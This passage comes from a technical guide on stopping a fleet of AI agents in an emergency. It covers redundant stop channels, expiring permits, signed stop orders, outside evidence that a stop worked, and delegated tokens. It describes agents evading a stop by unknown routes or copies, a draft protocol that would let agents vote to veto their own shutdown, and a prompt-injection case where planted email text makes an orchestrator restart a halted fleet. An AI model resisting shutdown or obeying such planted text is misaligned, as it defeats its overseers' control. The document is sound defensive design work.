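5. He crosses out the code and reports the stop to the other owner.

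The call might take three minutes, during which the runaway refunds would cost $6,000. After a SIM swap, a thief could answer the callback, but he wouldn't have the card. If the owner's phone is out of service, the company could let the person on duty act on a correct code alone, but only to stop the system, never to restart it.

An individual draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, in April 2026 would replace the card with cryptographic keys that two people exchange in person. Like the card, the keys aren't meant to prove that the speaker is acting voluntarily.

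### A second channel is a second way in

The main objection to adding channels is that each one gives attackers another target. The hardware that administrators use to manage servers remotely has a poor security record. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, software that runs on the management processors of servers from several makers. An attacker who could reach such a processor over the network could bypass its login and take control of the server. In June CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. If a company had connected these processors to the internet so that it could shut down its servers in an emergency, intruders could have used the flaw to shut them down too, or to do more serious damage.

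Whether a second channel is worth the risk depends mostly on what an intruder could do with it. Suppose the channel has a 1% chance of being broken into each year, and an unneeded halt costs the company $20,000. If the channel can only stop the agents, it adds an expected loss of $200 a year. Suppose also that the company has one emergency a year, the first channel fails in 2% of emergencies, and each failure lets the refunds run for another hour at a cost of $120,000. If the second channel also fails 2% of the time, independently of the first, it saves about $2,350 a year (0.02 × 0.98 × $120,000).

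If the second channel could also reinstall the servers' software, a break-in might cost $1 million. The expected loss would then be $10,000 a year, and the company would be better off without the channel. These figures are invented, and a company whose agents can do more harmful things than issue refunds would value a second way to stop them much more.

The best reply to the objection is therefore to build a channel that can do nothing but stop the agents, and to keep it off the public internet. A management processor is a poor choice because it can also restart a machine or load new software. If a company has to use one, it can put a simpler device in front of it that passes on only the command to cut the power. An intruder who reached that device could still halt the business repeatedly, so the company would need a way to shut off a misused channel without disabling the other one.

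### Two channels for the example company

The first channel is the existing stop page. Anyone on the internet can find it, flood it with traffic or look for bugs in it, so the company sets the server to ignore every connection that doesn't come through an encrypted tunnel. It stores the keys to that tunnel only on the two tablets. An owner can still connect over any mobile or Wi-Fi network.

The second channel is a phone call to a technician, who cuts the power to a device the agents can't work without. The company can't unplug its rented cluster, so it buys a small gateway of the kind described earlier, which holds the only key to the payment system, and installs it in a hosting company's building that is staffed day and night. It also routes stock orders, outgoing email and requests to the language model through the gateway, and blocks every other route out of the cluster. When an owner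 calls, the technician on duty follows the card procedure and switches off both of the gateway's power supplies. The agents can then no longer pay anyone or reach their model. Conventional programs on the cluster, including the scheduled job, keep running, so an owner still has to shut those down afterwards.

This call doesn't depend on the identity provider, the company's DNS server, the stop page or the cloud provider. An impostor could trick the technician into cutting the power, but the technician has no login that would let the impostor do anything more. A mobile-network console could cut the same power faster and without him, but it would be one more networked device for the company to patch and attackers to probe.

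The gateway is the expensive part, and the whole fleet halts whenever it breaks down. A company whose agents only drafted replies for staff to send would not need it. For this company, at $2,000 a minute, the gateway probably pays for itself.

The two channels could still fail together. The tablet and the owner's phone use different carriers, but those carriers may rent space in the same cables, so the company should ask them whether they do. The owner should also keep the code card in her wallet, not in the tablet's case, or she could lose both channels if one bag is stolen.

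## How the stop signal reaches the system, and how to know it worked

When the chief operating officer touches her key, the stop page's server has a signed order, but the agents are still running. The order must then reach the gateway, the enforcement point that carries out the stop. Afterward, the owner must check whether the stop worked without relying on the fleet's own reports.

### Push, poll and expiring permit

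Engineers can connect the server to the gateway in three main ways.

In a **push** design, the server sends the order as soon as the owner signs it. The gateway checks the signature, refuses all further requests from the agents and confirms this to the server. If no confirmation comes, the server resends the order every second. This is the fastest design, but if the connection is down or an intruder is blocking it, the order doesn't arrive and the gateway keeps passing on requests.

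With polling, the server publishes a flag that reads "run" or "stop", and the gateway fetches it every ten seconds. The owner's order changes the flag, and the gateway acts on it at the next fetch. Because the gateway starts every exchange, it can reject all incoming connections, which gives attackers fewer ways in. But an intruder who blocks the fetch also prevents the gateway from receiving the stop order.

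The server signs an **expiring permit** that lets the fleet run for the next 30 seconds. The gateway asks for a new permit every eight seconds and passes on requests only while it has a valid one. To stop the agents, the server stops signing new permits. An intruder can't prevent a stop by blocking the connection, because the agents stop when the permit expires.

Each design's worst-case stopping time is a sum, counted from when the server accepts the owner's order. The table uses the example of the runaway refunds, which cost $2,000 a minute.

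| Design | Worst-case stopping time | Example | Refunds lost | If the connection is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | delivery + checking + halting | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 s | $233 | No limit |
| Poll | poll interval + checking + halting | 10 + 1 + 5 = 16 s | $533 | No limit |
| Permit | remaining permit life + clock error + halting | 30 + 1 + 5 = 36 s | $1,200 | 36 s at most |

Halting takes up to five seconds because the gateway may already be sending some payments when it starts refusing new ones. The delay is longest when the stop order arrives just after a fetch, for polling, or just after a renewal, for permits. If the gateway treats several failed fetches in a row as an order to stop, polling also gains a time limit and in effect becomes a permit.

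These sums need to use the slowest measured times, which can be much longer than the typical ones. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system for cutting off compromised agents. In its stress test with 63 agents, the median time from an alert to the first decision was between 0.40 and 0.45 seconds, but the slowest decision took 14.59 seconds.

If a permit names an expiry time, such as 14:32:30, a slow gateway clock makes it last too long, and anyone who could keep setting that clock back could extend it indefinitely. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, has each machine time the permit with a counter that only runs forward, so no clocks need to be compared. The machine starts counting when it sends its signed request and subtracts a safety margin, so the permit always ends there before it ends on the servers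 that granted it. An ordinary counter drifts by only a few thousandths of a second in 30 seconds, so the full second allowed in the table is generous.

A company can combine push and permit. The gateway opens a connection to the server and keeps it open for both orders and permits. A stop then normally takes about seven seconds, and the permit limits how long it can take if the order gets lost.

### What a signed stop order contains

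For the gateway to check the owner's order by itself, the order needs seven fields.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All agents behind the live gateway | Someone using an order for the test fleet on the live one |
| Level | Halt at once | Someone weakening the order to "finish current tasks first" |
| Issuer | Chief operating officer, key 1 | An order that nobody can trace to an owner |
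| Time | 14:32:05 UTC, 5 December 2026 | Someone presenting an old order as a new one |
| One-time number | A long random number | Someone sending a copy of a genuine order |
| Expiry | 15:32:05 UTC, 5 December 2026 | A copy arriving after the gateway has deleted its list of used numbers |
| Signature | Made with the owner's hardware key over all the other fields | Forging an order or changing any part of it |

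*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a similar set of fields for approvals. In this Internet-Draft (a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF), the approver's key signs a hash of the exact action, a one-time number, the intended recipient and a validity period.

The expiry is a deadline for accepting the order, and the stop lasts until an owner lifts it. The deadline should be long, because if the network delays an order for ten minutes and the gateway rejects it as stale, the agents keep running even though an owner has told them to stop. The one-time number already blocks copies, so the company can allow an hour. A late restart order is more dangerous than a late stop order and should expire within a minute or two.

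The gateway checks signatures with the owners' public keys. These aren't secret, but an intruder who replaced one with his own could sign valid orders, and one who deleted them all would make the gateway reject every genuine order. The keys should therefore be stored on the gateway itself, where nobody can change them over the network. They should not be in the cluster's secrets store or in a settings file that agents can edit, and the gateway should not have to download them when an order arrives. The drawback is that someone has to visit the gateway when an owner leaves. The technician can install the new list by hand after the chief executive has approved it.

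Permits need a separate key. The server signs a permit every eight seconds, so this key has to stay on a machine connected to the internet, where a thief is more likely to reach it. A thief who had the key could keep renewing the fleet's permit, so a stop order signed by an owner should override any permit, however recent.

### Cloudflare's emergency disconnect

Companies install the Cloudflare One Client on staff computers to send their traffic through Cloudflare's network. If that network fails, a company may want to disconnect all its computers from it at once, but the Cloudflare dashboard, the usual way to do this, may have failed too. Cloudflare's *Emergency Disconnect* describes a way to do this without the dashboard. Although the feature is unrelated to AI, it addresses the same problem of sending a stop order to a whole fleet without using the infrastructure the fleet relies on.

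1. The customer sets up a small web server outside Cloudflare. The client finds it by its numerical address, so a DNS failure cannot get in the way.
2. The customer gives Cloudflare the fingerprint of the server's certificate, a hash that identifies that one certificate.
3. Each client fetches a short file from the server at a fixed interval, which is 60 seconds in Cloudflare's example.
4. The client checks the certificate against the fingerprint and reads a single value, true or false.
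5. If the value is true, the client disconnects. If it is false, the client carries on as normal.

If the server is unreachable, the fingerprint is wrong or the file is garbled, the client keeps its current state. A fault at the customer's server therefore can't disconnect the whole workforce, but anyone who can block a computer from reaching that server can keep the computer connected. Computers can also get stuck disconnected if the server breaks down while the value is true. The customer can then switch the feature off through its own device-management software, if it set the feature up that way, or in Cloudflare's dashboard, which brings back the dependence the feature was meant to avoid.

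The file has no signature, timestamp or one-time number. The certificate is the only proof that the file is authentic, so an intruder who takes over the customer's server can disconnect or reconnect the fleet. The server's address and the fingerprint are ordinary settings in the customer's Cloudflare account. A program with permission to edit those settings could point the clients to another server or switch the feature off. If the example company copied this design, it would have to deny its agents that permission.

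A second mechanism needs no network. The client watches a local file that only an administrator can change, and reacts within 30 seconds. The dashboard, the customer's server and the local file can each disconnect the client, and it reconnects only when all three allow it. Cloudflare doesn't log disconnections triggered by the customer's server or the local file, because they happen without its involvement. A customer who wants proof of these has to collect it from the computers.

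### The Boston Dynamics robot stop

Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged walking robot. Its software stop works like an expiring permit, according to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*. An operator first tells the robot exactly how many "endpoints" to expect and how often each must check in. An endpoint is a program on another computer, such as the operator's tablet. Each one registers with the robot and then checks in repeatedly, and every check-in includes a stop level:

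- "cut" removes motor power immediately;
- "settle then cut" makes the robot try to stop and sit down first;
- "none" allows the motors to have power, but doesn't switch them on.

The motors can run only while every registered endpoint has checked in on time with "none".

After each check-in, the robot sends a new challenge number, and at the next check-in the endpoint must return that number with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer. Any program can work out the correct answer, so it shows that the endpoint is running and responding, but not who is operating it. The robot needs a separate login to establish that. A permit for AI agents needs a signature, because a runtime actor could easily flip the digits too.

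According to comments in Boston Dynamics' source code (2022), when check-ins stop, the robot tries to reach a safe position after a first timeout. After a second timeout, typically three to four seconds later by default, it cuts motor power whatever position it is in. If the first timeout is nine seconds, power would go off about 12 to 13 seconds after the last valid check-in.

The operator's side of the Boston Dynamics (2023) program checks in every third of the timeout by default, so one lost message does not stop the robot. When the operator presses stop, the program sends "cut" immediately and repeats it at every later check-in. The robot stops when any of those messages arrives, or when the timeout expires if none does. This combination of push and permit suits the example company.

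A false stop can damage the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that the robot drops if motor power is cut abruptly, and encourages operators to let it sit first where possible. Operators can also make the protection almost worthless by setting a very long timeout, because the main endpoint allows up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. Since software version 3.3, they have been able to run the robot without the service.

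### Stopping or continuing when contact is lost

Cloudflare's clients carry on when they lose contact with the customer's server, whereas the robot stops when it loses contact with its operator. Both choices are reasonable, because a walking robot that nobody can control may injure someone, while a disconnected laptop mostly inconveniences its user.

The example company can estimate whether its agents should stop or carry on when they lose contact with the gateway. Suppose, as with the second channel, that it has one emergency a year, a blocked stop costs $120,000 and an unneeded halt costs $20,000. If the connection is down in 2% of emergencies, carrying on costs an average of $2,400 a year, so stopping is cheaper only if it causes less than one false stop every eight years. If the connection is down in 30% of emergencies, carrying on costs an average of $36,000 a year, and stopping is cheaper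 even if it causes almost two false stops a year. An intruder who blocks the connection on purpose pushes the share of emergencies without a connection towards 100%.

Longer permits cause fewer false stops. With a renewal every eight seconds, a 30-second permit lapses after three lost renewals in a row. If each renewal has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, that happens about four times a year (3.9 million renewals × 0.01³). A 40-second permit lapses only after four losses in a row, or about once every 25 years, and the extra ten seconds cost at most $333 in an emergency. The company therefore chooses 40 seconds, which raises its worst-case stopping time to 46 seconds. But real losses come in clusters, and a two-minute network fault would outlast either permit. The company therefore also gives the gateway a second internet connection.

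The permit server can break down too. A second server would help, but the company must decide whether the gateway needs a permit from one server or both. Suppose each server is down 0.1% of the time and has a 1% chance of missing a stop order, independently of the other. If one permit is enough, the fleet loses its permission to run only when both servers are down, which is 0.0001% of the time, but a stop fails about 2% of the time because a server that missed the order keeps renewing its permit. If the gateway needs both permits, a stop fails only 0.01% of the time, but the fleet loses its permission to run about 0.2% of the time, or 17 hours a year. Boston Dynamics requires every endpoint to check in, which favours stopping. At the example company, an owner's signed order goes directly to the gateway and overrides permits, so the gateway can reasonably accept a permit from either server.

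### Expiring tokens for AI agents

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) applies the idea of an expiring permit to AI agents. It is one author's Internet-Draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it was due to expire on 30 July 2026. It proposes a network of regional authorities that certify agents and can shut them down. At each check-in, an agent sends evidence that nobody has tampered with its software, and the authority returns a "liveness token", a signed statement that the agent is currently trusted to run. The token refers to the agent's certified public key, identifies the specific installation and has an expiry time.

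Before dealing with the agent, other services check the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, and whether the authority has revoked the agent's certificate. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because even if an agent ignored its own expired token, a payment company, for example, would still refuse its requests. It works only if those services make the check.

How long an agent may run without contact depends on its risk tier.

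| Tier | Aylward's examples | Check-in | Limit without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, minimal | Chatbots, filters | Every 24 hours | None |
| T1, low | Coding assistants | Every hour | None |
| T2, medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour, using stored approvals |
| T3, high | Critical infrastructure | Continuous | 5 minutes, then only safe operations that the authority has approved in advance |
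| T4, restricted | Weapons | Real-time | Cannot run without contact |

The limits on running without contact are looser than the check-in intervals suggest. A trading bot checks in every five minutes, but if it lost contact just before a shutdown order, it could keep running for up to an hour. The example company's agents would probably belong in the same tier. Coding assistants have no limit, so an intruder who had hijacked one could avoid the shutdown by cutting its connection to the authority.

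In the two highest tiers, Aylward also lets agents vote to reject a validly signed shutdown order that looks anomalous to them, such as an order to shut down a hospital. If more than 75% agree, they ignore the order, restrict themselves to safe operations and alert a human review board. The vote is meant to protect against a compromised authority, but it also lets the agents veto their own shutdown. A fault or injected instruction that affected most of the fleet could control the vote.

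### Sent, received, applied and stopped

Suppose the chief operating officer's order is meant to make the gateway cut the agents off from the outside world and the cloud provider shut down the cluster's machines. Ten seconds later, her tablet shows only the gateway's confirmation that it has applied the order, so the fleet may not have stopped.

Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, lists five facts that such a reply can fail to distinguish: someone decided to stop the system, a server sent the order, the enforcement point received it, the enforcement point applied it, and an observer saw the intended effect. Evidence for one of these does not prove the next. The order may get stuck in a queue after it is sent. The enforcement point, such as a gateway, may receive the order but reject it because the signature is wrong, or apply it correctly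 while an agent reaches the internet by a route that nobody knew about. Abak's text is an Internet-Draft by an independent researcher, and the only implementations it lists are partial ones by Abak, so it is more useful as a list of distinctions than as a tested method.

The draft requires a separate result for each place the order has to reach. In the example, the gateway's result is "confirmed" and the cloud provider's is "unconfirmed", so the tablet must not show the whole stop as confirmed. Even two confirmations would cover only the places on the company's list, which may be incomplete.

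A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the order may not have arrived, or the gateway may have applied it and the reply got lost. The owner should treat the stop as unconfirmed and call the technician, who can cut the gateway's power. Abak points out that attackers could withhold replies to force unnecessary shutdowns. An unnecessary power cut does little extra harm if the owner has already decided to stop the agents.

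The company has to check separately any operation that was under way when the stop took effect. If the gateway sent a payment at 14:32:04 and applied the stop at 14:32:05, the stop neither blocked nor reversed that payment, so the company has to ask the payment provider what happened to it.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that actions in common agent software sometimes take effect after the software has reported a cancellation or a timeout. Khan tested six widely used frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, with small programs that involved no AI model, and recorded exactly when each action took effect. Khan then built a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate blocked all the violations Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each action, provided that no action could bypass it.

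*Airlock* compares what several agent tools do when someone cancels a task. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". CrewAI, one of the frameworks Khan tested, has limits on time and repetitions but no stop command.

The software that runs the cluster can also mislead an operator. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and an operator can force the deletion of a pod that doesn't respond. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that a forced deletion does not wait for the machine to confirm that the pod has ended. A report on Red Hat Bugzilla includes the command's warning that the resource "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". In that report, the pod had already disappeared from the list of running pods, so an operator who checked only that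 list would think the agents had stopped.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which three checks wrongly suggest that an agent's work has stopped. The agent puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside company. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees its process end. But another program can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Access tokens can also keep working after they are revoked. In tests that the researchers built themselves, cancelling a task did not prevent an action the agent had already scheduled, but blocking the action at the point where it would take effect did prevent it.

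The method reports that the revoked authority can no longer cause new effects, that it still can, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. The owner's tablet could likewise show "stopped", "still running" or "unknown", with "unknown" as the default until independent evidence arrives.

### Evidence from outside the runtime

Abak counts an observer as independent only if the component being checked controls neither the observer nor the place where the observer's records are kept. A program with a different name or its own signing key doesn't qualify if it runs on the same cluster. The example company could use several outside sources.

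| Evidence | Who has it | What it shows | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected credentials | A tester outside the cluster, who sends a harmless request with a test agent's login | The gateway no longer accepts that login | It covers only one login and one route |
| Payment records | The payment company | No new payments after a given time | A payment already under way may appear later |
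| Model use | The model's supplier | No requests from the company's account | An agent may be using another account or model |
| Network traffic | The cloud provider | Less data leaving the cluster | Ordinary programs send data too, and one agent may send very little |
| Running machines | The cloud provider | The cluster's machines are off | An agent may have started a copy elsewhere |
| Power draw | The operator of the building | The computers have gone idle or lost power | Small loads are hard to see, and backup power may bypass the meter |

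If the gateway's log contains requests refused after the stop, the gateway is working, but something in the cluster is still running and trying to act. If the log contains none, the agents may have stopped, or they may have found a route that bypasses the gateway.

Power draw is a useful check on a shutdown because an agent can't alter the readings of an electricity meter it can't reach. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a building's power use as a fixed overhead plus the power used by the AI work. After a complete halt, the meter should therefore show only the overhead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that an inspector has to know about generators and other power sources on site, and suggests cameras or physical inspection to confirm that particular machines are unplugged.

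Both works concern large AI developments, where the signal is strong. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of a site with 10,000 high-end AI chips at about 10 megawatts, and finds that small sites have no power signature that an outsider could recognise. A program that issues refunds may run on a single server drawing one kilowatt, a ten-thousandth of the large site's power. The example company can't use this evidence, because it rents machines in a building it shares with other customers, and its model runs at the supplier's site.

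*How to Catch a GPU* also rates external network traffic as weak evidence of a training run, since most of the data moves between machines inside the building. Traffic is more useful for checking on agents that issue refunds or send email, because both actions require sending data out.

### A drill for the example company

Every three months, when the owners practise with the test fleet, the company should test the whole route from the signed order to the last payment. It should repeat the test after any change to the gateway, the keys or the network. Once a year, at a quiet hour, it should stop the live fleet, because the live fleet may have connections that the test fleet lacks. Each quarterly drill has five parts:

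1. **An ordinary stop.** The owner stops the fleet while the queue is full and several test payments are under way.
2. **A lost connection.** The team disconnects the gateway from the stop page's server and both permit servers before the owner gives the order. The permit should lapse and the last payment should go through within 46 seconds.
3. **Bad orders.** The team sends the gateway a copy of an old order, an expired one, one with an altered level and one meant for a different fleet. The gateway should refuse them all.
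4. **A lost reply.** The team blocks only the gateway's reply. The fleet should stop, and the owner's tablet should show "unknown" until outside evidence arrives.
5. **A delayed action.** Before the stop, a test agent schedules a payment for two minutes later. The gateway should refuse it when the time comes.

The team should record the time of each step separately, since a single total would not show where the delay was. It also has to compare the clocks beforehand. If the payment company's clock is four seconds behind the gateway's, a payment that went through after the stop could appear to have gone through before it. The times for an ordinary stop might look like this:

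| Event | Source of the time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides to stop the agents | A colleague with a watch | 14:30:40 |
| The owner signs, and the server sends the order | The stop page's server | 14:31:30 |
| The gateway receives the order | The gateway | 14:31:31 |
| The gateway starts refusing requests | The gateway | 14:31:32 |
| The last payment goes through | The payment company's test system | 14:31:36 |
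| The owner sees outside evidence of the stop | A colleague with a watch | 14:32:20 |

In this example, the equipment took six seconds, within its seven-second limit, while the owner took 50 seconds to find her tablet, open the page and enter her PIN. At $2,000 a minute, her delay cost about $1,670 and the equipment's delay cost $200, so the company would save more by keeping the tablet within her reach than by buying a faster gateway.

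## Delegated tokens: lending the right to stop without lending more

In the drill, the owner was awake and had her tablet nearby. At three in the morning she may sleep through the call, and so may her deputy. By the earlier estimate, neither owner answers within ten minutes in 4% of night-time emergencies. The company pays an on-call engineer to answer, and he probably gets the first alert. If he answers 95% of the time, independently of the owners, the chance that nobody answers falls to 0.2% (0.04 × 0.05).

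A colleague in Singapore could hold the right to stop the agents while it is night at head office. If the company lets a watchdog (an automatic monitor outside the runtime) trigger the stop, the watchdog would also need a credential.

A delegated token is a credential that lets one party use a limited part of another's authority for a limited time. An owner could give the engineer a token to stop one fleet of agents. It should not let him restart the agents, stop a different fleet, change the list of owners' keys, lend the right to anyone else or act under the owner's name. Handing him the owner's hardware key and PIN would be simpler, but he could then do everything an owner can, including restart the agents, for as long as he kept the key, and the record would show the owner's name.

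### How token exchange works

OAuth is the set of standards behind the screens that ask whether an app may see someone's calendar. If the person agrees, an authorization server gives the app an access token, and the calendar service accepts the token instead of a password. The standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. At the start of the engineer's shift, the exchange could go like this:

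1. The chief operating officer logs in to the stop page with her hardware key. The page receives a "subject token", which represents her. Its "may_act" field contains the engineer's name, meaning that he may act for her.
2. The engineer logs in with his own key, and the page receives an "actor token", which represents him.
3. The page, which the standard calls the client, sends both tokens to the authorization server. It also specifies where the new token will be used (the gateway) and what it should permit (a stop).
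4. The server checks both tokens, finds the engineer's name in "may_act" and applies the company's own rules.
5. The server issues a new token. The "sub" field identifies the chief operating officer as the person represented, and the "act" field identifies the engineer as the person acting.

The actor token is optional. Without it, the new token identifies only the chief operating officer, and the gateway cannot tell the engineer from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, as opposed to delegation. The gateway should therefore reject any stop token without an "act" field. Checking the client's identity is also optional, but if the server skips it, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.

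The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It suggests limiting what a token permits and how long it lasts, but leaves the decision to each server. In its delegation example, the new token expires almost an hour later than the two tokens the client exchanged for it. The company therefore has to write its own rule that a stop token permits only a stop.

When a token is exchanged again, the new one can list the earlier actors inside the "act" field. Jones and colleagues treat that list only as history, which services must ignore when deciding whether to allow a request. So if an agent obtained a stop token and passed it through another service, the gateway would have to judge the request by that service alone. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for checking the whole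 chain, because the standard has none that work across different companies' products. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe who is acting, including agents. Both are individual Internet-Drafts. The example company can avoid the problem by making its gateway reject any stop token that lists an earlier actor.

### Binding a token to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. If the engineer's stop token were a bearer token, a thief who found it in a log file could halt the business.

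Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe how to make a stolen token useless without the client's private key. The client creates a private key and a public key, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. With each request, the client sends a fresh signature made with the private key. The signature covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks that the signature is genuine and that the public key matches the hash in the token.

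DPoP has two weaknesses for a stop order. First, its signature doesn't cover the request body, which would normally contain the order. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body, but an intruder who controls a server that relays the order could still change "halt at once" to "finish current tasks first". The engineer's key should therefore sign the complete order, as the owner's does. Second, malicious code running inside the client can use the private key without copying it, so the key should be on a device that the engineer has to touch before it signs.

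Mutual TLS achieves the same binding when the encrypted connection opens. The client presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, a standard by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, specifies that the token contains a hash of that certificate and that the service must refuse the request if the certificate doesn't match the hash. Browsers handle such certificates awkwardly, so this method suits a watchdog's server better than an engineer's phone.

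### Tokens that holders can narrow but not widen

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, without contacting the server that issued it, but from which nobody can remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, in *Macaroons* (2014), built it from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The service starts with a secret root key K and an identifier, and each restriction adds a step:

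s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "live fleet only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "stop only")

The macaroon contains the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. To lend it to the engineer until morning, the deputy computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 08:00"), adds the new restriction and replaces s₂ with s₃. To remove the time limit, the engineer would need s₂, which he can't work out from s₃. The service that checks the macaroon has K, so it can repeat the calculation and compare its result with s₃.

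The deputy could do this while the authorization server was down, which is impossible with token exchange. But the engineer could lend the macaroon to someone else just as easily. Macaroons are also bearer tokens unless one of the restrictions requires a key. A bigger drawback is that the gateway would need the root key, K, to check a macaroon, and anyone who stole K could create one with any rights the gateway recognises, possibly including a restart.

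Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key version that avoids this but is slower. On their test machine, an RSA signature took 458 microseconds, compared with 2.8 for HMAC. That difference matters to a service that handles thousands of requests a second, but not to a stop that the company uses a few times a year. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no formal standard. For the stop, the company is better off with an ordinary signed token. Macaroons would be more useful inside the fleet, where an orchestrator allowed to refund up to $200 could give each sub-agent a token to refund one customer at most $50.

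### A stop token for the on-call engineer

The engineer's token for one night shift might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss":   "stop-page-server",
  "sub":   "chief-operating-officer",
  "act":   { "sub": "on-call-engineer" },
  "aud":   "gateway-live-fleet",
  "scope": "stop",
  "nbf":   1796500800,
  "exp":   1796544000,
  "jti":   "night-shift-5-december",
  "cnf":   { "jkt": "hash of the engineer's public key" }
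}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the gateway that may accept it. The "jti" field identifies the token itself, so that the company can cancel it. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and they make the token valid from 20:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 until 08:00 the next day.

The token permits only what is in "scope", and without a "may_act" field the authorization server has no grounds for issuing a token to someone else on the engineer's behalf. The token therefore contains no separate fields for "no restart" or "no further delegation". The gateway also enforces both limits. It accepts a restart order only with an owner's own signature, whatever the token's scope, so a mistake at the issuing server can't let the engineer order a restart. The token can't prevent him from handing his key and PIN to a friend,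 or from stopping the agents because a caller has deceived him.

When an order arrives with this token, the gateway checks that:

1. the issuing server's signature on the token is genuine;
2. the token is for this fleet and the current time is within its limits;
3. the order is for a stop and "scope" allows one;
4. the engineer's key signed this exact order, and its hash matches the one in the token;
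5. the order's one-time number is new and the token is not on the gateway's list of cancelled tokens.

The gateway can do all this while the issuing server is down, because it stores that server's public key next to the owners' keys. Campbell and colleagues distinguish such self-contained tokens from ones that a service can check only by asking the authorization server. A stop token should always be self-contained. The engineer has to collect it at the start of his shift, since he can't obtain one during an outage. If the stop page's server is down, either of the two permit servers can relay his order to the gateway, because neither can alter the order without invalidating his signature.

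An attacker who took over the issuing server could sign stop tokens for himself. To prevent this, the chief operating officer can sign a hash of each token with her hardware key when she grants it, and the gateway can check that signature too. She could sign a week's tokens at once, each with its own start time, instead of signing one every evening.

### The price of working offline

Suppose someone steals the engineer's phone and hardware key an hour into his shift, and has seen him type the PIN. Because the gateway checks his token without contacting another server, it may still accept the token after the company has cancelled it. The thief could use it for up to 11 more hours. A one-hour token would end the risk sooner, but if the issuing server failed, the engineer would within an hour lose the right to stop the agents.

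Birgisson and colleagues list four general ways to revoke a credential: make it expire very soon, require fresh evidence with each use, check an outside record such as a list of cancelled tokens, or split the credential so that the holder must fetch a missing part. All four need recent contact with a server, so none lets a token keep working through a long outage and also stop working immediately when the company cancels it.

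The most advanced standard for the third method is *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026). It lets an issuer publish the current status of its tokens for other services to look up. Unlike the individual drafts, it comes from the IETF's OAuth group. In November 2026 it was queued for final editing before publication.

The gateway could fetch such a list every minute and keep the latest copy. The company must then decide whether the gateway should accept a stop order when it can't fetch a new list. If the gateway refuses, the stop again depends on a server that may be down in an emergency. If it accepts, a thief can use a cancelled token by blocking the list. With the earlier figures, an unneeded halt costs $20,000 and a blocked stop costs $120,000. Accepting the order is cheaper unless, while the list is unavailable, misuse of a cancelled token is more than six times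 as likely as an emergency in which the engineer needs his token. For a restart token, refusing would probably be better, which is another reason to keep restart rights out of any token that works offline.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse a valid credential even if nobody has stolen it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

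The compiler got some of its authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and it could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a credential that identifies a file and permits access to it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and no ordinary user would have a capability for the billing file.

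Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, warns that AI agents will produce many more confused deputies and recommends capabilities for them too. In the running example, suppose the orchestrator keeps a token for stopping and restarting the fleet in the cluster's secrets store, for use during maintenance. An owner halts the agents because of the runaway refunds, but the orchestrator keeps running. It then reads a supplier's email with planted text claiming that maintenance is over and the fleet must resume, and sends a restart order. The order passes the gateway's checks because the token is genuine and unexpired and the orchestrator has the right key. Those checks establish who sent the order, but they don't detect that it serves whoever planted the text.

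Capabilities are weaker protection here than they were for the compiler. The compiler's programmers could write fixed code that used one capability for statistics and another for debugging output. An agent chooses among its tokens partly based on text it reads, and an attacker may have written some of that text. A wrong choice can do far more harm with a token that can restart the fleet than with one that allows a single $50 refund. Binding the token to a key doesn't help if the key is also in the runtime. The safest course is to keep stop and restart rights out of the runtime.

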